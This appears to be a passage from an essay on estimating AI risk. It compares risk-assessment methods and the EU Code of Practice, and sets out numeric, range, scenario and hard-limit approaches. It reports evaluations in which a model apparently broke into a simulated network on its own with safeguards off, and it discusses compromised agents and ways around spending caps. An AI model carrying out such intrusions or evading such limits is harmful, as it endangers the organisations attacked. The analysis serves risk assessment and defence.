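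The jump between the same two models is smaller on a graded test than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

The two results are compatible, because an attack on a network succeeds only if every step in a long chain succeeds. The institute's weaker network had 32 steps. A model that has a 90% chance of completing each step, and cannot retry, finishes all 32 only 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. Risk analysts who record only whether the whole attack succeeded can therefore miss steady progress until it is nearly complete, and would get earlier warning by tracking the steps.

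The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore poor evidence about how often attackers will break into real companies, but it is good evidence of a regime change, because the comparison model, Sol, still failed. It is also evidence that such attacks take little time or money, since the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

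This kind of change affects the three methods differently. Wisakanto and colleagues let assessors assign a lower likelihood to a scenario when the system lacks an ability that the scenario requires. Such an argument about Sol would have been sound, but it would no longer have held for Astra. Jones and colleagues' forecasts don't carry over to a new model either, but a developer can refit them from a few hundred or thousand new requests.

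SaferAI's method takes a benchmark score as its input, so a user can update the estimate for a new AI model without waiting years for data on attacks. But once a model can solve every task in the benchmarks, the estimate cannot rise any further, just as a volatility model with no state above 3% cannot represent a volatility of 6%. The estimates for those high scores are also the least certain. The human experts disagreed more about the number of attackers and the damage as the tasks got harder. Much of the data behind the no-AI estimates was already two or three years old.

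A number for an AI risk therefore needs a model version and an expiry date. A sensible expiry date is the release date of the first model that does clearly better on the relevant tests.

### Shared experts and missing scenarios

Eight of SaferAI's nine sets of estimates come from a single AI model playing five people. Murray and colleagues found that the model's answers varied less than the human experts', possibly because the five roles were too alike. For the scenario that both assessed, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage, in some comparisons more than ten times larger. Nobody knows which is right. But if many companies used the same model as their expert, their estimates would all err in the same direction, so agreement between them would be little evidence that they were accurate.

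A standard workbook poses a milder form of the same danger. Wisakanto and colleagues give assessors examples for each level of harm, which makes results from different companies easier to compare, but they warn that assessors may anchor on the examples and fail to imagine anything else. Companies that all start from the same examples may all miss the same scenario.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model how defenders would respond or whether safeguards would keep attackers from using the AI, which makes their estimates too high. They also acknowledge leaving out new kinds of attack, non-financial harms, and the far tail of the damage, which makes the estimates too low. No one can tell which errors are larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the estimates to compare risks and see whether those risks are rising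 or falling.

Wisakanto and colleagues aim for breadth instead, but their final report card leaves out the number of scenarios. It shows the highest risk level among them, so that milder scenarios do not dilute a severe one. If a system has 100 independent scenarios, each with a one-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%, yet its report card would look the same as that of a system with only one such scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues also call correlated failures across several AI systems a crucial unsolved problem.

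Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model will produce a harmful answer. Their method does not estimate whether anyone will then use that answer to cause harm.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. By signing its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify, as the Act defines that term. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a range, a position on a grid or a word such as "moderate".

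They also have to set risk tiers in advance, based mainly on what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for errors in the assessment. When they decide to release a model, they must explain why they find the risk acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Letting developers choose how to express their risk estimates is reasonable, because requiring a percentage for every risk would mostly produce invented numbers. But a reader cannot tell from a "moderate" rating whether it assumes that safeguards fail independently, or what would raise it to "high". The code's value will depend on how much of their reasoning developers disclose and how closely regulators examine it.

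### The case for numbers and the case against

Murray and colleagues argue that current practice does not measure risk. Developers typically test for a dangerous capability and apply agreed precautions if they find it, but nobody can say how much the precautions reduce the risk or whether they are enough.

Numerical estimates also reveal disagreements that would go unnoticed if everyone just called an increase in risk "significant". In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimates of each step's chance of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were up to 70% lower. Better data on attackers and damage would do the most to settle the disagreement.

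A number can also be backtested and proved wrong, unlike a verbal rating such as "high risk." UBS's 29 exceedances in 2007 showed that its model was faulty because the bank had committed to a 1% threshold.

The main objection to putting a number on AI risk is that it gives false assurance. Hacker and colleagues survey criticism of the EU's approach, including the charge of "risk theatre", in which formal assessments give an appearance of control while the risks remain undefined. They also cite the problem that lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each model a systemic risk competently and reach incompatible results, with no principled way to choose between them.

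Words can give false assurance too. AIG described its chance of having to pay out on its default protection as "remote", which did as much harm as a numerical probability would have. But people can also use numbers to control risk. UBS's desk could keep buying super-senior tranches because these positions hardly changed the figures the bank used to control risk.

The claim that numbers can be corrected is weaker for rare events than for VaR. Ten exceedances in 250 days are enough to reject a 1% VaR. But if a developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at one in 1,000 when it is really one in 100, the error could go unnoticed for decades. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 98% under the first figure and 82% under the second, so such a period would hardly distinguish them, and the estimate is unlikely to be corrected from experience in time to be useful.

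People can still check the parts of a total risk estimate, such as how often a safeguard misses or whether a model can complete a given step. There is therefore a strong argument for putting numbers on the parts, but only a weak one for putting a number on the total. Whoever publishes a total should also publish the parts, and someone without a stake in the model's release should check them. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously degrade the results.

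### Ranges, scenarios and hard limits

A range is the simplest compromise. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in 1,000. Even a range this wide may be enough for a decision. If one in a million is already intolerable, the developer should not proceed, and if one in 1,000 is acceptable, more precision would change nothing. Better data is necessary only if the highest acceptable probability lies inside the range.

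Stress scenarios don't require a probability. A hospital can ask what would happen if its triage model gave wrong advice for a day before anyone noticed, and how staff would find out. It can also work backwards from a disaster, as banks do in reverse stress tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy result by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now, which they can do without knowing the probability of an attack.

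Some limits, like the leverage ratio for banks, do not depend on a risk model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents and its payment system lets each spend at most $5,000 a day without a person's approval. The company cannot lose more than $5 million a day through unapproved payments, even if a single flaw compromises every agent. This limit holds for any tail index or correlation, provided the agents cannot change it.

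In Nagaraj and Lee's model of irreversible harms, removing an agent's ability to cause the harm keeps working as attackers improve, while detection has to keep up with them. They also recommend limiting shared dependence on any single AI model before problems occur. These conclusions rest on the assumption that no reviewer can stop the harmful action in time. If a person can stop it, monitoring is more useful than it is in their model.

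Hard limits block useful work along with harmful work, and a crude limit encourages people to get around it, for example by splitting a large payment among many agents.

### Which risks allow a probability

The right form for an estimate depends on what evidence people could collect. The table sorts some examples.

| Risk | What people can defend | What it would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| One version of a triage tool misclassifies a patient | Probability | Thousands of checked cases from similar patients |
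| A model gives a harmful answer to a request like those in its tests | Probability, for up to about 1,000 times as many requests as in the test | A forecast from near misses, refitted for each model |
| A known type of attack gets past all of a developer's safeguards | Upper bound on the probability | Tests of all the safeguards together, using the 3/n rule |
| AI agents with capped payments lose money | Upper bound on the loss | The caps and the number of agents |
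| AI increases ransomware damage | Probability for some steps, scenario for the total | Tests of each step, and expert judgement of attackers' numbers and behaviour |
| One flaw disables an AI model in hundreds of hospitals | Scenario, with an upper bound on the number affected | A register of which hospitals use the model |
| Criminals invent a new kind of attack with AI | Scenario | Imagination and past surprises |
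| AI makes governments quicker to strike in a crisis | Scenario | Knowledge of how those governments decide |

A risk can move between these groups. Until GPT-6 Astra, an AI model breaking into a hardened company network without human help was only a scenario. The institute can now measure how often it happens in a simulation with the safeguards off. The chance that someone will use such a model to break into a particular company's network next year still depends on who has access to one, what they want and how well the company defends itself. No test has measured these factors.
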